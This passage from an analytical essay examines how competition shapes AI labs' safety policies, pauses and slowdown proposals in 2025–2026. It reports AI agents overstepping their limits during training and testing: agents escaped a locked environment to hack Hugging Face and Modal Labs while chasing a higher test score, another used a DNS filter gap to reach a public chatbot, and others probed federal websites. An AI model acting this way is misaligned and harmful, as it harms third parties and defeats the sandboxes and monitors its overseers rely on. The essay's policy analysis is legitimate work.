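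Established rivals explain most of the haste. Google responded to ChatGPT only after its release, and OpenAI declared its code red in response to a Google product that had overtaken its own. The launch of ChatGPT is the only good example of a company hurrying to get ahead of products that did not yet exist, and the feared competitors probably included Google, which was already established in AI. DeepSeek may have added to the pressure in 2025, but by then it was selling competing models. None of the episodes since then shows a leading lab changing a date because of a start-up with money and no product. Such a start-up could still influence a lab's long-term plans for chips and staff, which outsiders would be much less likely to notice.

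## Safety commitments tied to rivals, and pauses by leading labs

Leading labs publish voluntary policies on the safeguards they need before training or releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all written that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. These clauses are only plans, but in them the labs explicitly link their caution to competition. Outsiders can otherwise only infer that link from release dates.

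### Clauses about competitors

When OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

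The clause lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards, within limits. If criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, a second model that offers the same help adds less danger than the first did. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases an equally capable model that stops only 50%. OpenAI could let its own rate fall to 60% and still have stronger safeguards than the rival. The added risk would depend on how easily criminals could use the rival's model instead.

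A newcomer can trigger this clause only by releasing a dangerous system. A start-up with money but no product cannot trigger it, so the clause covers existing competition, not the threat of entry.

Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticized the clause, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published online, argues more broadly that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI is vague about how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If so, OpenAI could lower its standards without using the clause. OpenAI still described the framework as its foundation in May 2026, when it published a separate document on legal requirements. In August it said it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release, which would tighten it.

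From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organization GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

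Anthropic's stated reason for giving up the promise is that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic concedes in the policy that no lab has yet faced this situation. It gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure that had not yet forced it to choose.

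Anthropic replaced the old promise with three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
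| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first row nearly compares a secure leader with a threatened one. Anthropic promises to wait if it is secure, but the promise lapses when a challenger gets close. The condition covers models a competitor will soon develop, so even a newcomer with nothing on sale could end the commitment if Anthropic thought the newcomer was close enough, though OpenAI or Google would probably end it first.

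The promise may not delay Anthropic for long. Suppose Anthropic needed eight months to build its safety argument and its nearest competitor was four months behind. Anthropic would have to delay for four months at most, and could then go ahead without the argument. Labs have typically held the record on Epoch AI's index for only three or four months.

The condition in the second row is harder to meet when there are more competitors, because one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If each competitor independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that its models were safe, the chance that all of them could do so would be 64% with two competitors but only 33% with five. A new entrant could therefore weaken Anthropic's commitments even if it never overtook anyone.

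Anthropic has promised no delay if its rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is also when competition is most likely to make labs hurry. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, and the competitor commitments were still in the July version of the policy. The company also plans to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do. The revision thus removed a unilateral promise but, unlike OpenAI's clause, did not directly authorize weaker safeguards. The difference may be small in practice, because a lab that would once have had to stop can now continue with safeguards that it considers inadequate for the industry.

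Google DeepMind included a similar but vaguer condition in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. That condition could cover both established rivals and newcomers, and it could apply before anyone releases a dangerous system. Semafor reports that the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' help.

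### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its work twice in 2026 without waiting for its rivals, each time after its own models had got out of the environments where it was training or testing them.

On 21 July OpenAI said that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then gradually resumed the work.

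On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Another reason for the slowdown was early evidence that its coming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Smaller training runs continued, but some projects were paused for longer than two weeks. At the time of the announcement, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many experiments that did not yet meet its new security rules.

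The new rules made research more expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to stop the activity that triggered it.

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not join the pause. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Anthropic may have been right that its models were under better control, though it too had disclosed that models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing.

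The need to keep staff may have given OpenAI a commercial reason to pause. Several people who had led safety work there had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause. Competition for staff can therefore counter the pressure to hurry that comes from competing for customers.

The second pause began with a training run on 20 September. An agent was supposed to practise searching an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filter on the system that translates website names into addresses and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of those models with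 tools. The company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and making further attempts to break its own defences.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, but the complete halt probably lasted only about six days. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI decided to stop development hours after disclosing on Friday 25 September that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI added that it expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

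OpenAI did not visibly lose its position because of either pause. At the end of November its best public model was level with Anthropic's. A loss might take longer to appear, because a training run that starts late in August affects products months later. Still, the pauses are evidence that a leading lab can sometimes stop while rivals are close.

The pauses are weaker evidence about how a lab would treat a danger that fell mainly on others. A model that breaks into other companies' systems during training exposes OpenAI to lawsuits, government action and lost customers, so stopping was in its own interest. Both pauses also ended once OpenAI had made specific repairs. A pause while researchers solved an open problem in alignment could last years, and no leading lab has tried one.

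### Calls for a joint slowdown

The labs were making these decisions alone, but they were also asking for a way to slow down together. On 4 June 2026, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself* that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, quotes Anthropic's reasoning that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a lab that carried on in secret "could inherit the lead". Goldstein thinks Anthropic understates the difficulty, since its discussion of arms control never mentions China.

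On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. akrolsmir's (2026) first-day copy of the signatory list has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and quotes an estimate that nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff, about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed by that evening.

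The signatories wrote that each company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Because they were describing their own employers, the statement is useful evidence that people inside the labs feel this pressure, but it does not show how much faster the labs go because of it. Labs can also use the claim as a convenient excuse for carrying on. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could wipe out humanity, objected that the statement played down the danger.

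A joint slowdown also raises a legal problem, as Geoff Penington of OpenAI pointed out when signing. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output, and an agreement among labs to hold back better models could look like a cartel. It would resemble one in sparing the labs the expense of racing, though it would also reduce the danger. Government involvement could make the agreement lawful, which may be one reason the signatories appealed to the US government.

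Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the statement on 12 September. He called for a global slowdown in AI development in an essay published days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI also called for a slowdown.

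Amodei published the essay less than two weeks after Anthropic released a new model, and about a month after the company said it didn't need to pause. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a lab may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still expect to gain nothing by slowing down first, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But a lab that wanted credit for caution without giving anything up would behave the same way, and we can't tell from the essay which description fits Anthropic.

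On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, which The Next Web described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise them over time. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

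A lab that had reached a limit of this kind would gain nothing from greater capability until it could show adequate safeguards, so it would have a reason to speed up its safety work. That would help if the standard of proof were high, but with a low standard, labs might race to produce the first argument that passed.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Labs can use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at tasks without making it much better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity would push them towards more reinforcement learning, and capabilities could keep growing under the limit. The two labs agree that a common limit is worth discussing,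 but they don't yet have a measure that would let them enforce it.

### The White House accord

The American government chose not to slow AI development. According to Condon, President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that critics wanted to stop its progress because it was leading China. Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers.

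On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities* with Trump. Its four points centre on independent audits and stronger internal controls, such as monitoring what models can do, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. He also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supports a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

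OpenAI signed the accord while its most capable models were still paused, but it did not require the other five companies to pause too. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and let the companies police themselves.

Audits could still make testing more careful. If every lab had to satisfy the same auditor before release, none would lose customers to a rival by testing properly. This would work only if the auditors could delay a release and had enough time and access to find serious problems. Outside evaluators have often lacked that time and access. Even then, the accord would let labs develop capabilities as fast as they could. It could also leave them more money for research, if better data centres made training cheaper.

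The accord does not bind Chinese labs, or newcomers that haven't signed. A signatory that feared being overtaken by one of them would have the same reason to hurry as before, and could leave the accord because it is voluntary.

### Whether safety rules protect incumbents

Critics of these proposals suspect that the leading labs want rules that would keep newcomers out. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main objections to the staff statement, including naivety about China and regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Critics also complained that the labs were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The newsletter says all these criticisms have merit.

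There are economic grounds for suspicion whatever anyone's motives, because some safety costs are the same for a small lab as for a large one. If audits, security staff and safety reports cost each frontier developer $100 million a year, that would be about 9% of the $1.1 billion that the start-up Ineffable Intelligence raised, but only about 0.25% of what Anthropic spends on computing power in a year at its recent rate. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* argues that OpenAI's 20% monitoring overhead will also make it harder to start building frontier models. This is a weaker example, because the overhead grows with a lab's computing and so takes a similar share of a small lab's budget.

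Restrictions on copying could protect leaders more than testing rules do. In the summer of 2026, Amodei called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", as quoted by Willison (2026). Distillation can help spread dangerous abilities, but it also lets challengers catch up cheaply, so a crackdown would reduce both misuse and competition. Amodei added that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

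Proponents reply that they want to restrain the most capable systems, which newcomers mostly don't have. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic recommends that any rule on which developers must submit safety analyses should try to spare smaller ones unnecessary work. People at young labs also signed the staff statement, including John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. If the statement were a plan to shut out challengers, it would hurt them too. Their support is some evidence that it isn't, though their companies are already well funded and the founders of future start-ups had no chance to object.

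The complaint that labs could simply stop by themselves is partly right, since OpenAI's pauses show that a lab can stop for days or weeks. Vie McCoy of OpenAI answered that the signatories were asking the government for something the labs couldn't do on their own. That answer is more convincing for a year-long slowdown, because rivals a few months behind would overtake the lab in that time, whatever its intentions.

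How much a safety rule protects the leading labs depends on its form. A limit on capability, like the one Altman and Brockman proposed, would make it easier for a newcomer to catch up, because the newcomer could keep improving while the leaders waited at the limit. But it could not use a better method to overtake them. Once every lab was at the limit, customers would choose by price, reliability and familiarity, and the established labs would have an advantage in at least familiarity. A requirement to pass expensive tests before selling anything would protect the leaders much more directly, especially if they helped write the tests.

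Rules that shut out newcomers might also slow the leaders down, as higher development costs for challengers did in the earlier example of preemption. The critics object to this weakening of competition, but someone worried about a race might welcome it. The slowdown would probably be small in AI today, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can all afford to comply, and most of the observed haste has come from them responding to each other.
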